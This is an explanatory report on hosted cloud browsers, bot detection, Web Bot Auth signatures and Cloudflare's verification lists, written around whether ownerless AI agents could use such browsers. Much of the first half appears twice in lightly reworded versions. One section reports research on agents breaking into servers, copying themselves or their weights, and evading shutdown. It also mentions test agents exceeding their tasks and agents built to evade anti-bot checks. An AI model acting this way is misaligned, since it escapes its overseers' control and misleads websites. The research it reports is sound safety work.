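# Hosted cloud browsers and AI agents without owners: chokepoint or borrowed reputation?

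## What is a hosted cloud browser, and why would an agent without an owner want one?

A hosted browser, often sold as a cloud browser, is an ordinary web browser that runs on a provider's servers instead of the user's device. A program controls it over the network to open and read pages, fill in forms and click buttons. Increasingly, that program is an AI agent, which is software built around a language model that works on a task over many steps and chooses the steps itself.

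Long before AI agents existed, developers ran browsers without a screen ("headless" browsers), mostly to test websites or copy data from them. *Browserbase* (Dhami, 2025), a profile of the company of that name, calls this older business a backwater of developer tooling. Agents changed that because software can use much of the web only through a browser. Some sites offer an API, an interface made for programs, but Browserbase, which rents out hosted browsers, says roughly 15% of the web has clean APIs. The company gives no source for the figure and benefits from a low one, so it is weak evidence. Still, the general point is hard to dispute, since airlines, insurers and government offices mostly build pages for people.

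Those pages do not admit every visitor. Many websites pay a bot-management company, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, to tell automated traffic from human traffic, and these companies have begun to recognise certain hosted browsers and let site owners admit them. An AI agent that nobody answers for might therefore rent such a browser and pass as a trusted visitor. Alternatively, the companies that rent out the browsers might be the ones who can keep it out.

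### What happens in one session

A session is one browser's run from start to shutdown. It begins when a customer's program sends the platform a request with a secret key, which usually ties the request to an account. Browserbase then starts a fresh copy of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, in one of its regions. It promises to have the browser ready in under two seconds and returns an address where the program can reach it. Cloudflare's equivalent service, Browser Run, works in much the same way. A script running anywhere can get a browser by sending an account number and a token.

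From then on, the program sends the browser commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol. Browserbase's *What is CDP (Chrome DevTools Protocol)?* explains that the inspection panel that opens when someone presses F12 in Chrome is a separate process that communicates with the browser through the same protocol. An agent uses the protocol in a loop. The program fetches the page's text or a picture of the page, the language model (which may run on a different company's machines) picks the next step, and the program sends the click or keystrokes back to the browser.

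The website interacts only with the browser in the data centre. It receives that browser's fingerprint, the combination of screen size, graphics hardware and settings that sites use to distinguish browsers. It also receives a network address, which belongs either to the platform or to a proxy, a relay between the platform and the website. Browserbase offers proxies in several parts of the world, including residential ones, whose addresses belong to home internet connections. Neither the fingerprint nor the address shows where the agent itself runs.

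Cookies and stored data disappear at the end of a session unless the customer chooses to keep them. Browserbase calls this option Contexts. The customer logs in to a site once and saves the state, and later sessions start already signed in. Browser Use, another provider, has profiles that do the same. Browserbase also keeps a video replay and network logs of every session, and a person can watch the browser live and take over a step, such as typing in a security code. Browserbase markets all this as a debugging aid, but it also lets the platform hold a fuller account of what an agent did than any one website the agent visited.

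### Platforms and product browsers

Browserbase is a platform that rents browsers to customers, who bring their own agent and whichever model they like. Anchor Browser, Kernel, Browser Use Cloud, Amazon's AgentCore Browser and Cloudflare's Browser Run are platforms of the same kind. Cloudflare is unusual among these providers because it also protects websites against bots. Its public directory lists Browser Run as verified and as an "intermediary", Cloudflare's label for a service that end users can control.

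A product browser, by contrast, comes only as part of an AI product, and nobody can attach a different model to it. OpenAI has the longest line of these, starting with Operator in 2025. ChatGPT's agent mode followed within the year, and by October *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Web Browser* (Bowden, 2025) described it as available to paying users inside OpenAI's own desktop browser. The 2026 successor is the Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. According to *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI's instructions for letting the browser into a website, Akamai still files the traffic under "ChatGPT Agent", and one of Cloudflare's firewall settings is still called "ChatGPT Operator". OpenAI also signs the browser's requests so that a site can check where they came from.

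ChatGPT's Cloud browser originally could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so a task that needed either stopped. OpenAI added sign-ins on 25 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user types the password into a form that the model cannot see, and the signed-in session stays on OpenAI's machine until it expires. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks by default before it visits a new website, and it is designed to ask again before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Tasks can continue after the user closes the laptop, and users can schedule tasks to start by themselves. The person may therefore be absent for long stretches, but there is always a paid account with OpenAI, which runs both the model and the browser. A rented browser does not ask for these approvals by default, so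 the customer has to build the checks.

Renting out cloud browsers is no longer a niche business, as figures for two of the sellers show. Sacra's *Browserbase*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, estimates Browserbase's annualised revenue at $45 million in October 2026, up from $5 million at the end of 2025. It also reports the company's claim, as of November 2026, of more than 35 million sessions a month across 10,000 customers. Dhami put the company's total at just over 50 million sessions by mid-2025, about a year and a half after its founding. At the claimed rate, Browserbase would now run that many in about six weeks. Kernel (2026) announced a $60 million funding round in December at a valuation of $600 million and claimed 4,000 companies as customers. Fourteen months earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Kernel raises $22M to power browser infrastructure for AI agents* (2025)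 had introduced it as a start-up founded that year. None of these figures gives the size of the whole market. Customers overlap, a "session" may last a few seconds or several hours, and the session counts come from the sellers. Even so, a platform handling tens of millions of sessions a month cannot have people look at each one.

### Who stands behind one booking

Instinct, a personal AI agent, rents browsers from both Browserbase and Kernel, and Sacra lists restaurant reservations among the errands it runs. If a woman asks Instinct to book a table, she is the end user. Instinct's maker is the customer, because it holds the account with the platform and pays the bill. The platform is Browserbase or Kernel, whichever supplies the browser. A model provider, which may be another company, supplies the language model that reads the booking page. The other two parties are the booking website and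 the bot-management company it pays to decide whether a visitor gets a page.

Each party mostly knows only its neighbours in the chain. The woman has agreed to Instinct's terms and has probably never heard of Browserbase. Browserbase knows Instinct's maker but doesn't need to know her. The website may have no contract with either company, and what its bot-management company can learn about the people further back depends on what the platform passes on. The chain is longer when Ramp, which sells software for company spending, uses Browserbase to fetch receipts from merchants' websites for its business clients, because the end user works for a client of Browserbase's customer. The chain is shorter with OpenAI's Cloud browser, because OpenAI supplies the assistant, the model and the browser.

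In all of these cases, there is a person behind the agent. If the booking goes wrong, or the agent turns out to be hoarding tables for resale, the trail leads from the website to the platform, then to the customer, and finally to a person who wanted something. An agent without an owner has no such person or company behind it.

### Agents without owners

An ownerless agent is an AI agent that runs and acquires resources with no person or organisation controlling it or answering for it. The idea comes from research on how people might lose control of AI systems. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, set out a "rogue replication" threat model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) summarise this threat model as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. They write that this could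 lead to a population of agents "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down".

Two other kinds of agent are easy to confuse with one that has no owner. A criminal's agent has a hidden owner who directs it, collects the proceeds and can switch it off, so the police have someone to look for. A sanctioned agent that exceeds its task, as some laboratories' own test agents did in 2026, may do real damage while nobody is steering it, but an organisation runs it and can be made to stop it and pay for the damage. The boundaries are not always sharp. Air and colleagues treat the deliberate release of self-spreading agents and replication on an agent's own initiative as separate threats, but the first can become the second if whoever released the agent loses interest or can no longer stop it. A website cannot tell from a page request alone which of the three kinds of agent sent it.

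The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for the skills an agent without an owner would need, using a set of tasks named RepliBench. The tasks fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider, which are similar to renting a browser. The strongest models did best at this early stage of getting money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones.

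The Institute cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones, that models would currently be unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and that it had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

Air and colleagues went further in May 2026 by testing the whole sequence in one run. They told agents to break into a deliberately weak test server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4 from a year earlier. Claude installed a different, openly available model, because its own weights stay with Anthropic. Its runs therefore do not meet the definition of self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which requires an agent to deploy a complete, working replica "of itself" without human supervision. Qwen3.6-27B,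 a small model whose weights anyone can download, did meet that definition, copying itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. It needs only one data-centre graphics processor, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to three more, in the US, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction at the start.

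Air and colleagues acknowledge that the servers were easy targets. Each had one known kind of flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. A real target would also need the right hardware, which few machines on the internet have. The agents were also following a human's instructions, and the evidence that models would copy themselves unasked is much thinner. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, but only after the experimenters had trained it on documents that gave it a motive. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. Agents can therefore copy themselves, at least onto weak targets, but an agent that does so unasked, keeps itself funded and survives attempts to remove it is still only a prospect. I think the early cases are more likely to be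 agents that a person starts and then stops supervising.

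## What is a hosted cloud browser, and why would an agent without an owner want one?

A hosted browser, often sold as a cloud browser, is an ordinary web browser that runs on a provider's servers instead of on the user's device. A program controls it over the network to open pages, read them, fill in forms and click buttons. Increasingly, that program is an AI agent, meaning software built around a language model that works on a task over many steps and chooses the steps itself.

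Developers ran browsers without a screen ("headless" browsers) long before AI agents existed, mostly to test websites or copy data from them. Dhami (2025), in *Browserbase*, a profile of the company, calls this older trade a backwater of developer tooling. Agents made these browsers more important because software has no other way to use much of the web. Browserbase, which rents out hosted browsers, says roughly 15% of the web has clean APIs, or interfaces made for programs. The company gives no source for the figure and sells an alternative to APIs, so the figure is weak evidence. Still, the general point is hard to dispute, because airlines, insurers and government offices mostly build pages for people.

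Many websites pay a bot-management company, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, to tell automated traffic from human traffic so that they can turn some visitors away. These companies have begun to recognise certain hosted browsers and to let site owners admit them. An AI agent that nobody is responsible for might therefore rent such a browser and pass as a trusted visitor. Alternatively, the companies that rent out the browsers might be able to keep it out.

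### What happens in one session

A session is one browser, from start to shutdown. It begins when a customer's program sends the platform a request with a secret key, which usually ties the request to an account. Browserbase then starts a fresh copy of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, in one of its regions and returns an address where the program can reach it. It promises to have the browser ready in under two seconds. Cloudflare's equivalent service, Browser Run, works similarly. An outside script sends an account number and a token, and gets a browser.

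From then on, the program controls the browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol. Browserbase's *What is CDP (Chrome DevTools Protocol)?* explains that the inspection panel that opens when you press F12 in Chrome is a separate process that communicates with the browser through this same protocol. An agent uses the protocol in a loop. The program fetches the text of the page or a picture of it, the language model (which may run on a different company's machines) picks the next step, and the program sends the click or keystrokes to the browser.

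The website interacts only with the browser in the data centre. It receives that browser's fingerprint, the combination of screen size, graphics hardware and settings that sites use to tell browsers apart. It also receives a network address, which belongs either to the platform or to a proxy, a relay that the platform places between the browser and the website. Browserbase offers proxies in several parts of the world, including residential ones, whose addresses belong to home internet connections. Neither the fingerprint nor the address shows where the agent runs.

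Cookies and stored data disappear when a session ends, unless the customer chooses to keep them. Browserbase sells this option as Contexts, which let a customer log in to a site once, save the state, and start later sessions already signed in. Browser Use, another provider, has profiles that do the same. Every Browserbase session also comes with a video replay and logs of its network traffic, and a person can watch the browser live and take over a single step, such as typing in a security code. Browserbase markets these features as debugging aids, but they also mean the platform can hold a fuller record of what an agent did than any one website the agent visited.

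### Platforms and product browsers

Browserbase is a platform that rents browsers to customers, who bring their own agent and choose their own model. Anchor Browser, Kernel, Browser Use Cloud, Amazon's AgentCore Browser and Cloudflare's Browser Run do the same. Cloudflare is unusual among them because it also protects websites against bots. Its public directory lists Browser Run as verified and labels it an "intermediary", meaning a service that end users can control.

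A product browser comes only as part of an AI product and is controlled by that product's model. OpenAI has built several, starting with Operator in 2025. ChatGPT's agent mode followed later that year, and by October Plus, Pro and Business users could also use agent mode through OpenAI's own browser, Atlas (Bowden, 2025, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Web Browser*). The 2026 successor is the Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's instructions for website operators who want to let it in, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, Akamai still lists the traffic under "ChatGPT Agent", and one of Cloudflare's firewall settings is still named "ChatGPT Operator". OpenAI also signs the browser's requests so that sites can check where they came from.

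OpenAI has quickly expanded what its cloud browser can do. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* now lists signing in to a utility account as an example task, whereas an earlier edition ruled out all sign-ins and payments. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that the change came on 25 August 2026. The user types the password into a form hidden from the model, and the signed-in session stays on OpenAI's machine until it expires.

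ChatGPT still asks by default before it visits a new website, and OpenAI designed it to ask again before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. The user may be absent for long stretches, because a task can continue after the user closes the laptop, and users can schedule tasks to start by themselves. But each task always belongs to a paid account, and OpenAI runs both the model and the browser. By contrast, a customer who rents only a browser and supplies the agent decides whether that agent ever asks for permission.

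Estimates of the size of the rental business depend on the source. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Browserbase* that the company's annualised revenue was $45 million in October 2026, up from $5 million at the end of 2025. The profile also reports Browserbase's claim, as of November 2026, of more than 35 million sessions a month across 10,000 customers. Dhami put the company's total at just over 50 million sessions by mid-2025, about a year and a half after its founding. At the rate it now claims, Browserbase would run that many in about six weeks. Kernel (2026) announced a $60 million funding round in December at a valuation of $600 million and claimed 4,000 companies as customers. Fourteen months earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Kernel raises $22M to power browser infrastructure for AI agents* (2025) had described it as a start-up founded that year.

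None of these figures measures the whole market. Customers overlap, a "session" may last a few seconds or several hours, and the session counts come from the sellers. But a platform with tens of millions of sessions a month cannot have people review each one.

### Who stands behind one booking

Instinct, a personal AI agent, uses browsers from both Browserbase and Kernel, and Sacra lists restaurant reservations among the errands Instinct runs. If a woman asks Instinct for a table for four on Friday, she is the end user. Instinct's maker is the customer, because it holds the account with the platform, say Browserbase, and pays the bill. A model provider, which may be another company, supplies the language model that reads the booking page. The booking website pays a bot-management company to decide whether to serve this visitor a page.

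Each party mostly knows only the parties next to it in the chain. The woman has agreed to Instinct's terms and has probably never heard of Browserbase. Browserbase knows Instinct's maker but doesn't need to know who she is. The website may have no contract with either company, and what its bot-management company can learn about the people further up the chain depends on what the platform passes on. The chain can be longer. Ramp, which sells software for company spending, uses Browserbase to fetch receipts from merchants' websites for its business clients, so the end user works for a client of Browserbase's customer. The chain is shorter with OpenAI's Cloud browser because OpenAI supplies the assistant, the model and the browser.

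In all of these cases, the agent is acting for a person. If it turns out to be hoarding restaurant reservations for resale, a trail leads from the website to the platform, then to the platform's customer, and finally to the person who wanted the reservations.

### Agents without owners

An ownerless agent is an AI agent that runs and acquires resources with no person or organisation controlling it or answering for it. The idea comes from research on how people might lose control of AI systems. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, set out a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, and says this could lead to a population of agents "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down".

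Two other kinds of agent are easy to confuse with an agent that has no owner. A criminal's agent has a hidden owner who directs it and collects the proceeds, so the police have a person to look for, and that person can usually switch it off. A sanctioned agent that exceeds its task, as some laboratories' own test agents did in 2026, may do damage while nobody is directing it, but an identifiable organisation runs it and has to answer for the damage. Air and colleagues treat the deliberate release of self-spreading agents and replication on an agent's own initiative as separate threats, but the first can become the second if whoever released the agent loses interest or the means to stop it. A website cannot tell from a page request alone which of these kinds of agent sent it.

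The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a set of tasks named RepliBench to test for the skills an agent would need to exist without an owner. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and that by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The tasks include passing the identity checks that guard financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider, both of which are similar to renting a browser. The strongest models did best at this early stage of obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later stages.

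The UK AI Security Institute cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones and that models would be unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

Air and colleagues went further in May 2026 by testing break-in and copying in one run. They told agents to break into a deliberately weak test server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Claude's weights stay with Anthropic, so it installed a different, openly available model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica "of itself" without human supervision, and Claude's runs do not meet that definition.

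Those of Qwen3.6-27B come much closer. It is a small model whose weights anyone can download, and it runs on one data-centre graphics processor, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. It copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, after a single instruction at the start, it spread from a machine in Canada to three more in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

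Air and colleagues acknowledge that the servers were easy targets. Each had a single flaw and none of the usual defences, the agents knew which machine to attack, and a real target would need graphics hardware that few internet-facing servers have. More importantly, the agents were following human instructions. There is much less evidence that models would do this unasked. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, but only after the experimenters had trained it on documents that gave it a motive; the control rate was 0.5%. Agents have therefore been shown to copy themselves, at least against weak targets, but an agent that does so on its own initiative, keeps itself funded and survives attempts to remove it is still hypothetical. An early case is perhaps more likely to involve an agent that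 a person starts and then stops supervising.

### What a hosted browser would offer such an agent

The copies in that experiment took over their machines by breaking in, which didn't require a browser. An agent that pays its way has to use websites to open accounts, order computing power and find some source of income. Saying that such an agent "wants" a browser means only that a browser is useful for almost any goal that involves the web, and implies nothing about the agent's inner life.

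The browser itself is the least valuable thing a platform supplies. Chromium is free, and Browserbase concedes in its own sales pitch that a self-run browser works perfectly well until a website blocks it within 800 milliseconds. Renting a hosted browser costs little too, at ten to twelve cents per browser-hour beyond a monthly plan, according to Sacra. The network address is more valuable, because a site is more likely to take a visitor for a customer if the connection comes from a household rather than an anonymous server. Saved logins are more valuable still, because the platform stores them and they outlast the machine the agent is running on, but the platform can also delete them.

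A hosted browser may also give an agent a better reputation. Browserbase's *Enterprise* page offers customers' agents "a verified identity" and promises that websites will see "something they can actually trust". An agent could get the machine, the address and the logins elsewhere, but trust is much harder to establish alone. It is the only one of these benefits that might justify the risks of a hosted browser to an agent with something to hide, since one company logs the agent's activity and can cancel its key. An ownerless agent can benefit only if it can get that reputation without an accountable person behind it.

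## How do websites recognise traffic from hosted browsers?

A platform's reputation helps an agent only if websites can tell which platform the browser belongs to, and ordinary bot detection does not identify the platform. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes how detection systems look for signs of automation in a request's headers (information the browser sends with every request), in the browser's characteristics and in its behaviour during a visit. Cloudflare combines such signals into a score for how likely the request is to have come from a program. A site that wants to admit one company's agents and refuse another's also needs to know whose program it is.

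### Why names and addresses fail

Websites have traditionally identified honest bots by their network address and their user-agent string, a header in which a browser or bot gives its name and version. In *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes finding search crawlers from Bing and Yandex in his server's logs. He checked the Bing crawler's address with a Microsoft tool and looked up the domain name for the Yandex crawler's address. Both checks worked because search companies control the addresses their crawlers use.

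Neither method works well for a browser that many customers share. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility*, an account of a 2026 DataDome report, warns that attackers can easily forge the user-agent strings that sites have allowlisted. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that even a legitimate agent may have reason to keep Chrome's string, since pages may not display properly without it.

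A website can't easily identify a platform by its IP addresses, because the platform often rents its servers from a cloud provider that owns the addresses and publishes them as its own. The platform then publishes the same addresses, but little ties them to the company using them. Buying a separate block is expensive, and the block may have a bad history. Residential proxies make identification even harder, because a site can't learn anything about the platform from a list of household addresses.

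An agent's operator could instead agree a secret password with every website, but Meunier and Major consider this impractical beyond a few partnerships.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, replaces the name a client claims with a digital signature on each request. The client and the website don't need to have dealt with each other before.

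The operator first makes a pair of matching keys, one private and one public. Software can use the public key to check that a signature was made with the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot operators, specifies Ed25519 keys, which are short and produce signatures that are quick to check. The operator keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a "key directory", a small file at a standard location on its domain.

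For each request, the operator's software selects which parts to sign, such as the domain and the path of the page. It writes them into a short text with the signing and expiry times. RFC 9421, an internet standard published in 2024, defines the format of this text. The software signs the text with the private key and adds three headers to the request. Signature-Agent gives the location of the key directory, Signature-Input lists the signed parts and the times, and Signature contains the signature.

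The website, or a bot-management company in front of it, rebuilds the same text from the request that arrived. It fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks that the signature matches the text and has not expired. The ticket seller SeatGeek wrote its own software to do this for requests from ChatGPT. According to SeatGeek's *Chasing Signatures*, the rebuilt text must match the original exactly, including every quotation mark and line break, and several early versions of the software failed because of such details.

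A site that checks a signature may find it valid or invalid, or may be unable to tell, for instance because the operator's key directory is offline. Meunier and Major want sites to keep this last result separate, since an outage at the operator's end is not evidence about whether the visitor is honest.

The site then applies its own rule. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a site can block all automated traffic, admit only signed bots, or admit signed bots to certain parts of the site. Akamai lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block a bot whose signature it has checked.

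Checking signatures adds little delay. SeatGeek measured 600 to 900 microseconds per ChatGPT request, about 3% of the average delay at its gateway, and it skips the check for requests without a signature. SeatGeek's main obstacle was compatibility. It wanted to run the check on the servers of Fastly, which delivers its pages, but the scripting language it used there did not support Ed25519.

### One request from ChatGPT agent

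On 4 August 2025, Willison set up a page that logged everything a visitor sent and told ChatGPT agent to open it. The user-agent string was the one Chrome 138 sends on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. The string didn't identify ChatGPT, which Willison thought was dishonest until he noticed the three signature headers, which held the following fields.

| Field | Value in the request | What it is for |
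|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | ChatGPT's domain | Tells the site where to find the public keys |
| Signed parts | Domain, method, path and the Signature-Agent header | A change to any of these breaks the signature |
| created | 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 | Time of signing |
| expires | 21:53:58 UTC the same day | The site should refuse the signature after this |
| keyid | A short code computed from the public key | Picks out the right key in the directory |
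| nonce | A long random string | Lets the site notice if someone uses the signature twice |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the purpose of the signature |
| alg | ed25519 | Names the signature method |
| Signature | A string that encodes 64 bytes | The signature itself |

To check this request, Willison's site would fetch OpenAI's key directory, find the key that matches the keyid, rebuild the text from the four signed parts and the other fields in Signature-Input, and use the key to test the signature against that text. The request reached his host's router about two seconds after signing, well within the hour.

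The draft requires operators to sign only the domain and the Signature-Agent header, but anyone who captured such a request could reuse its signature for any page on that domain until it expired. OpenAI also signed the path and the method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form, so a captured signature would work only for the same kind of request to the same page. However, SeatGeek found that the signed path leaves out anything after the question mark in a web address, such as search terms, and none of the four signed parts covers data that a form sends.

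Willison concluded that site owners now had "a rock-solid way to identify traffic from ChatGPT agent". That describes the signature fairly if "identify" means only showing that a request came from OpenAI's systems.

### What a valid signature proves

Meunier and Major define a valid signature as proof only that someone with a private key matching one in that directory signed those parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether it has permission to do what it asks. The protocol also cannot stop an operator with a bad record from switching to a new domain.

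An ownerless agent that controlled a domain could therefore publish its own key and sign its requests just as validly as OpenAI does. A site would recognise the agent from one visit to the next, but the signature would give the site no reason to admit an agent it knew nothing else about. The value of OpenAI's signature comes from what sites already know about OpenAI.

A signature also doesn't show that there is a person behind the request. Authenticating end users is outside the draft's scope, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could then use it to track that person. They prefer keys that stand for a company or a role. Xu and Li add that a signature doesn't show that an AI agent took part either, since a simple script can send requests under the same identity.

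Xu and Li propose testing for an agent separately. They gave eight language models 100 challenges, each a question about a long passage, and the models answered 96.5% correctly. They also recorded 720 visits to web shops by twelve people, six types of conventional bot and three types of agent. Software that used only what a website can observe sorted 95.8% of these visits correctly. The sample is small, and real operators may behave quite differently from the nine programs in the study. Even if either test were perfect, a site would learn only that a visitor was an agent, not who was responsible for it.

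Browserbase's product page, *Verified Browsers*, tells customers that a signature "proves it's legitimate", where "it" is the customer's agent. The company's documentation is more careful and tells developers that a valid signature neither grants access nor signs an agent into an account. Meunier and Major's definition supports the documentation. SeatGeek's engineers evidently agree, because they kept their firewall rules, rate limits and address checks for signed requests. They reason that a compromised or badly built agent could still send a harmful request with a valid signature.

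Another weakness is that the draft has no way to cancel a stolen key at once. The operator can only remove the key from the directory and wait for every site to replace its stored copy, which may take a day if the operator uses the lifetime in the draft's example. Until then, the thief can sign as the operator.

Most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major write that a site receiving an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". An agent that prefers to stay anonymous can leave its requests unsigned, and the site then has to fall back on ordinary bot detection.

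### An unfinished standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, had only just formed a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. On 1 September 2026, the IETF adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working-group document, replacing two earlier drafts, one about signing and one about key directories. The group intends the text to become a standard, but it is still at version 00 and will lapse on 5 March 2027 unless a new version appears. A blog post, *web-bot-auth*, gives 30 April 2026 as the group's deadline for submitting finished specifications. If that is right, the group was still some way from finishing four months later.

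The companies that already use the protocol mostly built their software for earlier drafts. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT's request gave its key directory as plain text, whereas the current draft requires a labelled entry so that one request can carry signatures from several parties. Sites may still accept the old form. But according to the January 2026 edition of Cloudflare's guide, the labelling that the new form needs makes Cloudflare's check fail, so a developer who followed the September draft exactly would have failed it. Companies will probably resolve this as they update their software, but for now "supports Web Bot Auth" can mean different things at different companies.

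The method's security is also disputed. In October 2025, Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned that the method might not be secure enough. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would be useless on any other connection. Meunier and Major's draft instead keeps the signature independent of the connection, so that a request can pass through proxies and still be checked at the other end. This means a copied signature keeps working until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Sites can ask for a fresh nonce or refuse one they have seen before, but the draft leaves both optional.

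### How an operator gets onto Cloudflare's list

Checking an operator's signature is of little use to a site whose owners don't know the operator, so in practice much depends on lists that bot-management companies keep. Cloudflare's list matters most because more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited websites sit behind its network (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, 2026).

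Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two requirements for a place on the list. First, a bot must identify itself honestly, in a way that Cloudflare can check every time. It can do this with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of addresses together with a stable user-agent string, or a domain name that matches its address. Second, the bot must not behave abusively. It has to obey robots.txt, the file that sets out where bots may go on a site, and keep its requests to a reasonable rate. Cloudflare must also not have seen it attack sites or evade their owners' wishes.

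The operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. Under the January 2026 instructions, an operator that wants to be recognised by signature chooses "Request Signature" as its method and gives the location of its key directory. The operator must also sign the key directory, which prevents someone else from copying it and registering in the operator's name. Cloudflare reviews the application, and a rejected applicant can read the reason. An accepted bot appears in a public directory.

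Web Bot Auth was meant to work between parties with no prior relationship, and registration partly defeats that purpose. Any operator can sign its bot's requests, but Cloudflare decides which signatures count as Verified, which gives it some of the power of a gatekeeper. However, neither a signature nor Verified status requires an identified person to answer for what the bot does.

Hosted browsers did not fit Cloudflare's older "verified bots" category, which was for services directed by their owner, such as a search crawler. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category, "signed agents", for agents that end users direct and whose platform signs their requests. The first four members were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

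Lee used two of Cloudflare's own products to explain the difference between signed agents and verified bots. Browser Rendering, Cloudflare's hosted browser at the time, could be a signed agent but not a verified bot, because customers decided where it went. URL Scanner, which used Browser Rendering to inspect web pages, could be a verified bot, because Cloudflare directed the scanning and the tool had its own signature.

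By November 2026, Cloudflare had merged the two categories into a single Verified label for crawlers and agents. A second label separates intermediaries from bots that only their operator directs. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase Verified* lists Browserbase as an intermediary and gives the location of its key directory. A Browserbase browser, which almost anyone could rent, therefore has the same main label as a search engine's crawler.

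The Verified label became less valuable at about the same time. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced that Cloudflare no longer let Verified bots in by default. Site owners can now allow a Verified bot, but whether it gets in depends on how the site treats that kind of bot. By default, Cloudflare still blocks bots that aren't Verified.

### Recognition by fingerprint

Browserbase also sells a second kind of recognition through its "Verified" sessions, which are different from Cloudflare's Verified label. These sessions run in a version of Chromium that Browserbase built for the purpose, with a real browser fingerprint that its bot-protection partners recognise. They appear to be running on Windows by default, whereas ordinary Browserbase sessions run on Linux. Browserbase says Verified sessions encounter far fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs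 out, and offers them only on a higher-priced plan.

A signature or a recognised fingerprint can get a browser past a bot check. A signature openly identifies the operator that sent the request, and any site can check it with a public key. Recognising a fingerprint depends on an arrangement between Browserbase and its partners. Browserbase names Cloudflare, Vercel, Stytch, Fingerprint and 1Password as identity partners, though not all of them protect websites against bots. A site protected by another company would have no public key to confirm that the browser came from Browserbase, and might take it for an ordinary visitor on a Windows computer.

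That makes the fingerprint harder to judge from outside. If a signed request causes trouble, the site owner can find the operator's name in the log. If the session was admitted because of a recognised fingerprint, the owner may know only that the site's bot-management company considered it legitimate. Browserbase offers Web Bot Auth as a separate beta feature, so a Verified session is not necessarily a signed one.

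Many agents use neither method and try to look like ordinary visitors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, found six that openly use Chrome-like user-agent strings with home or local IP addresses. Browser Use advertised that its agent gets around anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Twenty-one of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

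### How far acceptance goes

The largest bot-management companies now check signatures. According to OpenAI's instructions for website operators, updated in late November 2026, Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel automatically check signatures from ChatGPT's Cloud browser. AWS describes its own check for signatures from its AgentCore Browser. Kernel's customers can sign with their own keys by adding an extension to the rented browser.

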